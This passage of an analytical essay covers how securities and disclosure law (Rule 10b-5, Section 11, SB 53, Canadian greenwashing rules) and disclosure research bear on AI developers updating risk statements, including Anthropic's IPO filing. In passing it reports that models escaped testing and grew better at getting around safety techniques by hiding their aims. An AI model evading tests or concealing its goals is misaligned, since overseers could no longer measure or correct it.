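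| Justification | Changelog for every update, saying how and why the text changed | Published reason for each material framework change | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Good-faith protection | No express exception, but a fine requires intent or negligence | Exempts risk statements that were honest and reasonable when made | Same as California |

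## How US securities law treats outdated risk statements

Once a developer sells shares to the public, investors become another audience for its statements about risk. US securities law protects them against misleading statements, and courts have spent decades working out when a company must correct or update what it told them. The leading cases involve products such as cameras, engines and soft drinks, but the same rules apply to claims about AI models.

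### The two main rules

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The rule covers statements on web pages and in interviews as well as in financial reports. An investor who sues has to prove that the company meant to deceive or, in most courts, that it was reckless about the truth. The investor also has to connect the deception to a loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

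Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement. If that document contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact that the company had to include, people who bought the newly issued shares can recover their losses without proving that anyone was dishonest or even careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. Courts judge the document as of the day it took effect, so Section 11 doesn't penalize a company for what it learned afterward.

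Shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5 must show a fall in price, which can make revising a risk statement look dangerous. If a developer raises a risk rating and its shares drop 15% that day, shareholders may argue that the new rating exposed an old deception. But delay can make their claim much larger. Suppose a developer honestly but wrongly says that its safeguards work, and this keeps its share price $10 too high. Each month, investors buy 50 million shares at the inflated price and keep them. Those who bought before the developer discovered its mistake have no claim, because nobody was trying to deceive them. The developer should therefore owe nothing if it corrects the statement immediately, but if it knowingly repeats the statement for six months, it could owe the investors who bought during that time $3 billion.

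That sum depends on the developer repeating the claim. The result is less clear if the developer says nothing more and leaves the old claim in place.

### The duties to correct and to update

In the late 1970s, Polaroid told shareholders that Polavision, its instant home-movie system, was costing more than it earned. It did not tell them how far sales had fallen short or that production had stopped. A jury found this misleading. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), a federal appeals court in Boston overturned the verdict because the statement was accurate and had stayed accurate. The judges accepted a duty to correct and left room for a narrow duty to update statements that are clearly about the future and that people will naturally keep relying on.

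The appeals court in Chicago accepts only the duty to correct. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a shareholder sued over the company's optimistic statements about warranty costs. The court reasoned that whether a statement violates Rule 10b-5 depends on the circumstances in which the company made it, so later events can't turn it into fraud. It applied the same reasoning in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001). Abbott had filed its annual report eight days before the Food and Drug Administration sent it a threatening letter about its manufacturing. The court held that Abbott didn't have to amend the report, because companies may generally stay silent between scheduled reports unless a specific law requires disclosure.

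The appeals court in Philadelphia went further in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors that it aimed to keep its debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of its total capital. While that guideline stood, Quaker negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a deal that would push the figure to about 80%. The court ruled that a jury could find that Quaker should have told investors the guideline was no longer reliable. It rejected a similar claim about a looser forecast of earnings growth.

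The Quaker guideline resembles a safety promise. If a listed developer told investors that it would use at least a fifth of its computing power for safety research, then decided to use a tenth, the Philadelphia court might require it to disclose the change, but the Chicago court would not. The appeals court for California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has not clearly adopted a duty to update. A lawyer who had read all three opinions would probably advise against stating a fraction. Anthropic's description of its safety goals as "not hard commitments" should also make it harder to establish a duty to update them.

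A discovery about a model, unlike a change of plans, often shows that an earlier statement was wrong when it was made. In the earlier example of the failed filters, the weakness that researchers found in May probably existed in January, when the company made its claim. If so, even the Chicago court might require a correction, though nobody knew in January that the claim was wrong. The company could answer that it had only reported its January test results, which are still true. The outcome may depend on whether it wrote "our filters block" or "in our tests, our filters blocked."

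### Silence and half-truths

The Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a risk in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, including a type that would become much less useful under a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit with investors. In February 2018 it announced a drop in its storage business, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investment fund, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the trend and that failing to do so violated Rule 10b-5.

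The Court unanimously disagreed. An investor can sue under that part of the rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over pure silence, even if another regulation required the company to speak. The SEC can still punish the company for breaking that regulation.

A developer that has never told investors anything about biological weapons is therefore safer under Rule 10b-5 than one that published reassuring results and then cites them again after getting worse ones. The ruling gives companies some reason to avoid a subject altogether. It has less effect on registration statements, because Section 11 expressly covers required facts that a company left out.

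### Opinions about risk

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) is the leading case on statements of opinion, such as a "very low" risk rating. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies and others were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Investors sued under Section 11, arguing that the belief had turned out to be wrong.

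The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it is mistaken. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers told it the opposite. A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion.

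If an AI developer told investors that it believed a risk was very low, an outside critic's disagreement would not make the developer liable. METR's criticism of the "very low" rating in Anthropic's February report would be relevant mainly if it showed that the company had not done the analysis readers would expect. A developer would be more likely to be liable if it hadn't disclosed that its own safety team had concluded the risk was high.

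*Omnicare*, like SB 53's good-faith exception, helps a developer that honestly raises a rating. Federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have also applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

The risk factors in a company's filings can mislead investors even though they contain only bad news. In March 2018, Google found that a software flaw had exposed private information from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in its last annual report about the damage that privacy and security failures could do. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said its risk factors had not materially changed and didn't mention the flaw, which newspapers revealed in October.

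The federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It reasoned that a company may mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

The same court reached a similar result in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if the misuse had not yet hurt Facebook's business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case. Other appeals courts have been more forgiving, and one in Ohio has said that investors generally can't sue over a warning that something may happen when it is already happening.

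These cases are the best support in securities law for the view that disclosure law prompts companies to update their risk statements. Alphabet was sued for telling investors that its risks had not changed. An AI developer that warns its models "could" escape a test environment has a strong reason to revise the warning after a model escapes, at least if the escape is serious enough to matter to investors.

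### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress thought that fear of lawsuits was stopping companies from sharing useful forecasts, so in 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The act created a safe harbor that protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful" warnings about what could make the outcome different. The safe harbor also applies if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

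The act also says that it creates no duty to update a forecast. A company can therefore leave an old forecast unchanged without losing the forecast's original protection. The act doesn't settle whether courts can impose a duty to update for other reasons.

However, companies have to keep the warnings attached to their forecasts current. Baxter, a medical company, issued optimistic forecasts with a list of risks that it didn't update as its business changed. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss a lawsuit over these forecasts at an early stage, partly because the company might have known of more serious risks than the ones it listed. The court had rejected a duty to update old statements, but this ruling gave companies a reason to update the warnings they attach to new ones.

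The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present fact. "We expect our safeguards to withstand next year's attacks" is a forecast, but "our safeguards stopped 99% of attacks in testing" is a statement of fact. The safe harbor also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can sue over a forecast even when private investors can't.

The 1995 act's protection for forecasts also does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Congress gave less protection to companies that investors know little about. A new company can still rely on a doctrine developed by the courts, called "bespeaks caution," under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, but it offers less certainty than the statute. Researchers have tried to measure whether the act made listed companies more willing to share forecasts.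 If it did, a developer preparing its first offering would not get the same encouragement.

### The security statement on SolarWinds' website

*SEC v. SolarWinds* is the case that comes closest to involving an outdated safety claim. SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, posted a "Security Statement" for customers on its website in late 2017. The page said, among other things, that the company enforced strong passwords and gave employees access only to the systems they needed. SolarWinds sold shares to the public in October 2018 and left the page up. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products. As many as 18,000 customers had installed those updates.

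The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, on October 30, 2023, alleging that both had known for years that the page was untrue. Its complaint quoted a 2018 presentation in which Brown said the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable," and cited a system that used the password "solarwinds123." The SEC also objected to the company's risk factors, blog posts, podcasts, and first announcement of the hack.

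Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. He found the blog posts and podcasts too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. He also rejected the argument that SolarWinds should have rewritten its risk factors after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020. The existing warnings about hackers were severe, and he observed that very specific warnings could help an attacker or mislead investors in other ways.

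But he allowed the claim about the Security Statement to continue, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that its statements about passwords and access were false. It didn't matter that SolarWinds had written the page for customers, because anyone could read it, including investors.

For AI developers, the ruling means that a safety page or system card can lead to a securities case even if it wasn't written for investors. It also gives companies a reason to be vague, because the judge dismissed the claims based on general remarks about security but not those based on specific ones. The ruling is less relevant to outdated claims, because the SEC alleged that the company's page was false from the beginning. The judge did not hold that a company must revise a page that was accurate when posted.

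The remaining claim would have been hard to win. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown hadn't drafted the page, and that the company published it nearly a year before it had any public investors. In April 2025 the defendants asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, arguing, according to Winston & Strawn (2025), that SolarWinds had put the policies on the page into practice. The two sides announced a settlement in July, subject to the commissioners' approval.

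The SEC permanently dropped the case on November 20, 2025, before any court had decided whether the page misled investors. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) required no payment from the company or Brown, and both gave up any right to recover their legal costs. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and said it didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

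*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the SEC's dismissal of its SolarWinds case as part of a shift toward cases of outright fraud. It adds that many companies had feared a chilling effect on security teams that look for weaknesses, since a frank internal report could become evidence against the people who wrote it. AI safety researchers could have the same worry. The SEC's shift only partly removes it, because shareholders can still sue. SolarWinds' shareholders did, and the company settled for $26 million.

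### What Anthropic could say before its offering

Securities law also limits publicity around an offering. A company may not offer shares to the general public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company must make most written offers through its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors. If it breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund. In 2004 Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus, and Salesforce postponed its offering after its chief executive cooperated with a newspaper profile.

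Anthropic was cautious when it announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It used Rule 135, which permits a brief notice of basic facts, and said it had not yet set the price or number of shares.

Another rule lets a company keep publishing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives customers, and a system card fits this description fairly well. For a company that isn't yet public, the rule excludes forward-looking information, such as a forecast about superintelligence. A lawyer might therefore approve a system card but ask an executive to postpone an essay containing such a forecast.

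Some people see warnings that AI might kill everyone as advertising, though such warnings seem an unlikely way to sell shares. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter from the British politician Darren Jones, who noted claims that the talk of human extinction was "marketing hype" before AI companies went public.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, between the confidential draft and the public filing, and Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development in the month of the offering. The company might have said more without the publicity limits, but they did not stop it from revising its assessment to acknowledge greater risk.

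They also didn't stop Anthropic's staff from speaking publicly about risk. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, though he said that the risk from current models was low. He also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going.

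In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is the person or company with ultimate authority over it. So Anthropic would probably not be liable for a researcher's personal post, but investors could use the post as evidence of what the company knew. If a prospectus had implied that Anthropic had solved the problem of controlling future models, Hubinger's remark about the missing plan would have been very useful to them.

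Anthropic's response was also a public statement. The company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," a phrase vague enough that a court might dismiss it as sales talk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of the company's predicament with imaginary risk factors, including one that employees could frighten the public with their posts and might leave if the company stopped them from posting.

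### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that risk factors make up about 30% of the filing. In one of them, the company warns that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." Anthropic thus directly acknowledges the mechanism behind the chilling-effect view, but the warning doesn't show that the company has said less as a result. Companies list almost any conceivable way of losing money in a prospectus, though Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought this danger was real enough to mention.

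Some of the filing's wording seems designed to avoid Alphabet's mistake, because it discloses risks that have already materialized. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the filing as saying that the company's positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract," criticism from powerful politicians. The filing also says that criminals have already used AI in major cyberattacks. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the filing covers an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and models that escaped testing.

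Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result," Nolan reports. If that happens, the company may be slower to revise a risk rating simply because it hasn't noticed the problem.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot."

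Anthropic's filing is evidence to the contrary because it names existential risk, which few companies do when selling shares. In it, Anthropic also acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. That admission would make it harder for an investor to claim later that Anthropic had concealed views like Hubinger's. His remarks may have encouraged Anthropic to include the admission, though it might have done so anyway.

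Both observations fit the incentives in Section 11. A company can be liable for leaving out an important danger, so it has good reason to name every one. It has much less reason to say how likely each one is, because an opponent could challenge a specific number. The passages Nolan quotes describe what AI could do but don't estimate the odds, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Omnicare* would give a sincere estimate in the prospectus some protection. But a high number could also put off investors, so it is hard to know how far the lawyers were responsible for leaving estimates out.

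Chakravorti objects instead that the prospectus describes how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He says it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Securities law barely addresses this omission because its disclosure requirements depend on what matters to investors. A danger that would mostly harm other people is material only if it could also affect the value of the shares.

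Other developers may copy the wording. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the filing as a precedent for later AI offerings. A sentence about existential risk is informative when one company chooses to write it, but readers will learn little from it if every company's lawyers include it as boilerplate.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic sold shares for $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Section 11 compensates buyers only for losses measured from the offering price or the price they paid, whichever is lower. People who bought at $83 therefore can't recover anything under Section 11 while the shares trade above that price. If the price falls below $83 after a serious incident, they could argue that the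 prospectus had understated the risk, but they would have to show that the document was misleading on the day it took effect.

The company now has to describe its risk factors every year and report material changes to them in its quarterly reports. These deadlines should discourage long delays in updating them. An executive who approves a sentence saying that the risks haven't materially changed is making a new statement, and *Alphabet* shows that this can be expensive. President Trump has urged the SEC to let companies report every six months, which could lengthen the gaps between reports.

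Between reports, the SEC requires prompt disclosure of only certain events. A rule it adopted in 2023 gives a company four business days to report a cyberattack on its own systems after deciding that the attack is material. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a company's model attacks someone else. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, has a broader rule that companies should promptly disclose material information likely to affect the value of their shares. Nasdaq can discipline a company that breaks this rule, but investors generally can't sue over the violation.

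Two other rules discourage companies from withholding important news. A listed company that privately gives material information to investors or stock analysts generally has to make it public. Insiders who know something material can't legally trade the company's shares until the public knows it, so employees who want to sell have a personal reason to want the news released. Neither rule stops a company from privately informing a regulator such as the EU's AI Office.

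Anthropic's new forecasts can now qualify for the 1995 safe harbor, though those in its prospectus can't. It can therefore predict next year's risks with less exposure to private lawsuits than it had in October, if it labels the prediction as one and keeps the accompanying warnings current. But its exposure has grown in other ways. Courts generally presume that investors in a widely traded stock relied on its market price, which makes it much easier for thousands of them to sue together over a misleading statement, even if few of them read it.

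SEC staff comment on draft registration statements, and the agency normally publishes their letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the final version takes effect. The correspondence about Anthropic's prospectus may appear soon, and it could show whether the staff asked the company to be more specific about the dangers of its models and what the company changed in response.

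OpenAI is at an earlier stage. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported its draft filing on June 8. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* adds that the company announced the filing because it expected a leak, and that it hadn't decided when to go public. No public version was widely known by early December. Rule 10b-5 already applies to OpenAI because the rule also covers sales of private companies' shares. But investors have no public registration statement to compare with what the company's executives say.

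## What studies of corporate disclosure found

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have worked under these rules for decades, and researchers have compared what they disclosed when the risk of a lawsuit rose or fell. Most of this research is about earnings forecasts, which companies publish voluntarily. These forecasts resemble statements about AI risk in that managers know more than their readers, the facts can change within weeks, and a new forecast may make the old one look wrong.

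Some early evidence of a chilling effect came from executives. Skinner (1995), in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?*, cites surveys in which chief executives said fear of shareholder lawsuits made them reluctant to publish forecasts. But executives had their own reasons to want fewer lawsuits, so their companies' conduct is better evidence than their survey answers.

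### Early warnings of bad news

Shareholders usually sue after bad news causes a sudden fall in the share price. The longer a company holds the news back, the more investors buy at an inflated price and can later join a lawsuit. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that this gives managers a reason to warn investors early. He found that managers gave advance notice of bad earnings far more often than of good earnings.

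This incentive competes with an ordinary reluctance to share bad news. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) cites later research showing that managers tend to delay bad news. Both findings could be right if managers keep quiet about small disappointments but quickly announce those large enough to provoke a lawsuit.

The evidence that early warnings protect a company is mixed. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) reports that Francis, Philbrick and Schipper (1994) found more shareholder lawsuits against companies that made more voluntary disclosures. The disclosures may not have caused the lawsuits, because a company in trouble is likely to issue more warnings and also to attract more lawsuits. Skinner (1997) found evidence that early disclosure reduced the expected cost of resolving a lawsuit, even if it didn't prevent one. Similarly,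 an AI developer that promptly announced a failed safeguard might still be sued, but the announcement might limit what the plaintiffs could win.

The D&O Diary (2012), a blog about lawsuits against executives, describes research in which companies sued by shareholders had generally used more optimistic language than companies that weren't sued. The researchers concluded that toning down the optimism could be a simple way to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

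### When the danger of a lawsuit changes

The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts let researchers test the executives' complaint. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson examined 523 makers of computer hardware, software and drugs in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (2001). After Congress passed the law, more of these companies published earnings or sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been suppressing some forecasts.

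The evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress changed the law for every listed company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Technology companies were also growing quickly in the mid-1990s, which may have given managers more good news to share. Newswise reported in an account of an earlier draft that the SEC had seen little effect on disclosure. Rosen, a lawyer who reviewed the safe harbor two and a half years after it became law, wrote that it had "wholly failed" to produce more forward-looking disclosure.

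*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined companies named in 827 shareholder class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to hold earnings conference calls or publish forecasts. The forecasts they did publish reached less far into the future, were less likely to include numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. This is the strongest evidence in the field for the chilling-effect view, which predicts that disclosures will become vaguer, as these forecasts did.

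Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that these companies disclosed less but questioned what that showed about their reasons. Later research on 654 lawsuits filed from 2001 to 2015 also found that sued companies published fewer forecasts overall than similar companies that had not been sued. But the whole decline was in forecasts that conveyed good news or confirmed what investors expected. Warnings of bad news became more frequent and came earlier, and some companies that had never published forecasts began to do so.

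A 1999 court ruling allows a cleaner comparison. The federal appeals court that covers California and eight other western states made it harder for shareholders to bring fraud suits there. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the number of class actions fell 50% more in the western states than in the rest of the country. It also reports that the two groups published forecasts about equally often before the ruling, but three years after it the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5.

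So companies disclosed less when lawsuits were less of a threat, the opposite of what the chilling-effect view predicts. Houston and colleagues found the effect mainly in forecasts of bad news. Two other legal changes make it less likely that the cause was the collapse of technology shares in 2000, which might have affected Californian companies more than others. Nevada reduced companies' legal exposure in 2001, and companies there became less likely to publish forecasts. In 2007 a Supreme Court decision set a more uniform national standard and made suits in the western states easier again, and companies in those states became more likely to publish forecasts.

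Bourveau and colleagues found the opposite for *derivative suits*, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf, for example over self-dealing. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board of directors to act before filing such a suit. Boards usually refuse, often because most of their members are defendants. After these laws passed, companies published about 12% more earnings forecasts on the researchers' main measure. They also wrote about 7% more in the part of the annual report where managers discuss results, and made about 8% more voluntary filings about current events. Forecasts of both good and bad news increased and became more precise.

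Donelson, Kettell and colleagues dispute this result in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*. They found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits from 1996 to 2015, and they found no evidence of an effect on voluntary disclosure. If the laws didn't reduce the danger of a lawsuit, they can't show how companies respond when that danger falls. *Does shareholder litigation affect the corporate information environment?* (2020) concludes that the same laws left outsiders less well informed. Studies of these laws have therefore reported better disclosure, worse disclosure and no evidence of a change, so the 12% deserves little weight.

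| Researchers | What changed | Companies studied | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | A safe harbor protected forecasts | 523 technology and drug companies | Published more forecasts |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Shareholders sued the company | Companies in 827 class actions | Published fewer and vaguer forecasts |
| Houston and colleagues | A court made fraud suits harder | 467 western companies and 467 others | Published fewer forecasts, especially of bad news |
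| Bourveau and colleagues | States made derivative suits harder | Companies in states with and without the new laws | Published more forecasts of both kinds (disputed) |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when researchers count good news and bad news separately. Shareholders can sue over an optimistic forecast that turns out to be wrong, while a warning protects the company from the accusation that it hid a problem. A manager who fears a lawsuit therefore has reason to publish less good news and more bad news. Researchers who count all forecasts together may find that the risk of lawsuits increases or decreases the number of forecasts, depending on which kind is more common in their sample.

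The effect of a legal change also depends on which lawsuits it prevents. The 1995 safe harbor protects companies that publish forecasts but not those that stay silent about bad news. The 1999 court ruling made fraud suits harder whether the company had said something misleading or left something out. In the formula from the discussion of unraveling, the safe harbor lowered *c*, the cost of publishing, while the court ruling lowered both *c* and *s*, the expected penalty for silence. If *s* fell further than *c*, companies would disclose less, as they did. The two results are therefore compatible, even though both changes helped defendants.

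An actual lawsuit may also affect managers differently from the threat of one. Executives who have been questioned about their forecasts in a deposition may become cautious about giving numbers in a way that they would not after a change in the law. Derivative suits, by contrast, often have little to do with what a company told investors. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that shareholders who can no longer sue easily may demand more information instead, which would increase disclosure even if managers had never been afraid to speak.

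### How much companies changed their warnings

Forecasts show whether companies speak, but not whether they keep existing statements up to date. Nelson and Pritchard studied revision more directly in a 2016 journal article, measuring how much companies rewrote their risk factors from one year to the next.

From 1996 to 2004, most companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. The safe harbor gave them a reason to include these warnings and keep them current. In 2005 the SEC made risk factors mandatory for most listed companies. Nelson and Pritchard could therefore compare companies with high and low litigation risk before and after disclosure became mandatory.

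They first estimated each company's chance of facing a class action in a given year, based on factors such as its size, share returns and trading volume. The chance averaged 2.3% across all companies and 13% in the riskiest tenth. They then randomly chose 181 high-risk companies that had been in the riskiest tenth at least once before the mandate. They also chose 112 low-risk companies that had never been in the riskiest 40%.

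To measure updating, they broke each company's risk factors into every run of three adjacent words. The sentence "our filters may fail" contains two such runs, "our filters may" and "filters may fail." The score was the number of runs that appeared in both years' texts divided by the number that appeared in either. If each year's text has 1,000 different runs and 800 of them appear in both, there are 1,200 different runs in all, and the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Identical texts score 1. Risk factors from two different companies scored only about 0.02, so even a moderate score means a company copied much of its text.

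| Average similarity to the previous year | High-risk companies | Low-risk companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors voluntary (1996–2004) | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Risk factors mandatory (2005–2010) | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Nelson and Pritchard found that while risk factors were voluntary, the companies most exposed to lawsuits revised them more, wrote more and used simpler language. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for company size, auditor quality and how much each company revised its discussion of results. This supports the view that legal exposure prompts revision, at least when the law rewards companies for current warnings.

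After the SEC's mandate, low-risk and high-risk companies had almost the same average scores. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that the rule made a difference to companies that previously had little reason to publish useful warnings. The rule also made those companies write more. Before 2005, the typical low-risk company never had more than 600 words of risk factors, and the number rose sharply when the rule took effect. The typical high-risk company went from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010.

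The evidence that the mandate produced continuing updates is weaker. The low-risk companies' similarity score dropped in 2005, when many of them had to write long new sections, but it quickly returned to its earlier level. The high-risk companies repeated themselves more, and their average score rose from 0.55 to 0.62. The rule may not have caused that rise, because companies' discussions of results also became more repetitive during those years. Compared with those discussions, the low-risk companies' risk factors did become less repetitive. But the figures look more like a single large rewrite than continuing revision.

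SB 53 could have a similar effect. A developer might write a thorough safety framework to meet the law's first deadline, then review it every year and change very little. The assessments the developer publishes at each release would still have to contain new results, but the language around those results could become boilerplate.

Nelson and Pritchard also examined changes in legal risk within the same company. During the voluntary period, a company whose estimated chance of a lawsuit rose by 10 percentage points added about 124 words of warnings, but they found no sign that it copied less of the old text. This makes it less certain that fear of lawsuits led high-risk companies to update more. Those companies may have operated in faster-changing businesses and had more to update.

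Companies didn't remove warnings when their legal risk fell. Keeping an old warning has almost no downside, and deleting it would be embarrassing if the danger then materialized. Nelson and Pritchard expected companies to drop a warning only when it became obviously irrelevant, such as a warning in 2001 about the "Year 2000" computer problem. This suggests that legal exposure may discourage AI developers from lowering a risk rating even where it encourages them to raise one. Readers of a long list of dangers would then struggle to tell which still worried the company.

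Before risk-factor disclosure became mandatory, high-risk companies that wrote more about their risks tended to have more volatile share prices the following year, while low-risk companies that wrote more did not. This difference largely disappeared after the mandate. The amount that companies rewrote their warnings didn't help predict volatility in either group. A company can rephrase an old warning without adding any news, or add important news in very few words. Changing "our models could escape testing" to "our models have escaped testing" would barely affect the similarity score of a 6,000-word document, but it is the kind of revision at issue in the *Alphabet* case.

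The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes research on companies that began publishing risk factors only when the SEC required it. These companies then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because managers saw less danger of a lawsuit. If that explanation is right, a required warning can make a company more willing to speak about other things, because the warning helps protect it from lawsuits.

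### Canada's law on climate claims

Companies' response to a Canadian law on *greenwashing*, or misleading claims about environmental benefits, seems to be a clear example of going silent. Bill C-59, which became law on June 20, 2024, required companies to be able to substantiate environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognised methodology," according to legal commentary republished on Mondaq. The bill also let private parties take complaints to the Competition Tribunal from June 2025.

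Some companies reacted before anyone could sue under the law. In June 2024 the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers that had advertised a plan to reach net-zero emissions, removed the content from its website and said that the law created uncertainty. The government later accepted part of this complaint. *Budget 2025*, a summary by the law firm BD&P, reports that in its 2025 budget the government blamed the provisions for making investment less certain and sometimes setting back environmental work.

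Parliament loosened the law on March 26, 2026. Companies no longer have to follow an internationally recognized methodology, but they still need "adequate and proper substantiation" for claims about their business, according to Gowling WLG's *Environmental Claims and Greenwashing*. Private parties can no longer go to the tribunal merely because a claim lacks that support, though they can still bring a case under the broader ban on misleading statements.

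Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, wrote while the bill was pending that nobody had yet brought a private greenwashing case before the tribunal, although lawyers had expected cases soon after June 2025. The firm still welcomed the proposed changes because of the uncertainty and compliance costs. So companies may stop making public statements because of how they expect a law to work, long before a court interprets it. AI developers' lawyers are in a similar position with SB 53, which no court has interpreted.

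The removals had a chilling effect if companies deleted net-zero claims they had good evidence for because their lawyers couldn't tell which methodology would qualify. Readers may have needed those claims. But the law was intended to make companies delete claims they had no evidence for, so the removals alone don't show that the public lost anything useful.

Suppose companies publish 100 climate claims, of which 70 are sound. A new law leads them to delete 25 unsound claims and 10 sound ones. The number of claims falls by 35%, but the share that is sound rises from 70% to about 92%. Readers who can't check claims may be better off, even though they lose ten sound ones. To judge the Canadian law, researchers would need to know how well companies could support the claims they deleted, and whether they republished those claims after March 2026.

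Rogers and Van Buskirk found that companies' forecasts were about as accurate after a lawsuit as before. If the companies had mainly stopped making careless forecasts, the remaining ones should have become more accurate. Investors were also more surprised by later earnings, which suggests that they had lost useful information. Losing the optimistic tone that the D&O Diary describes may matter less. Houston and colleagues found that companies gave fewer warnings after suits became harder to bring. In that case, investors lost useful information because the legal threat had weakened.

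### What carries over to AI developers

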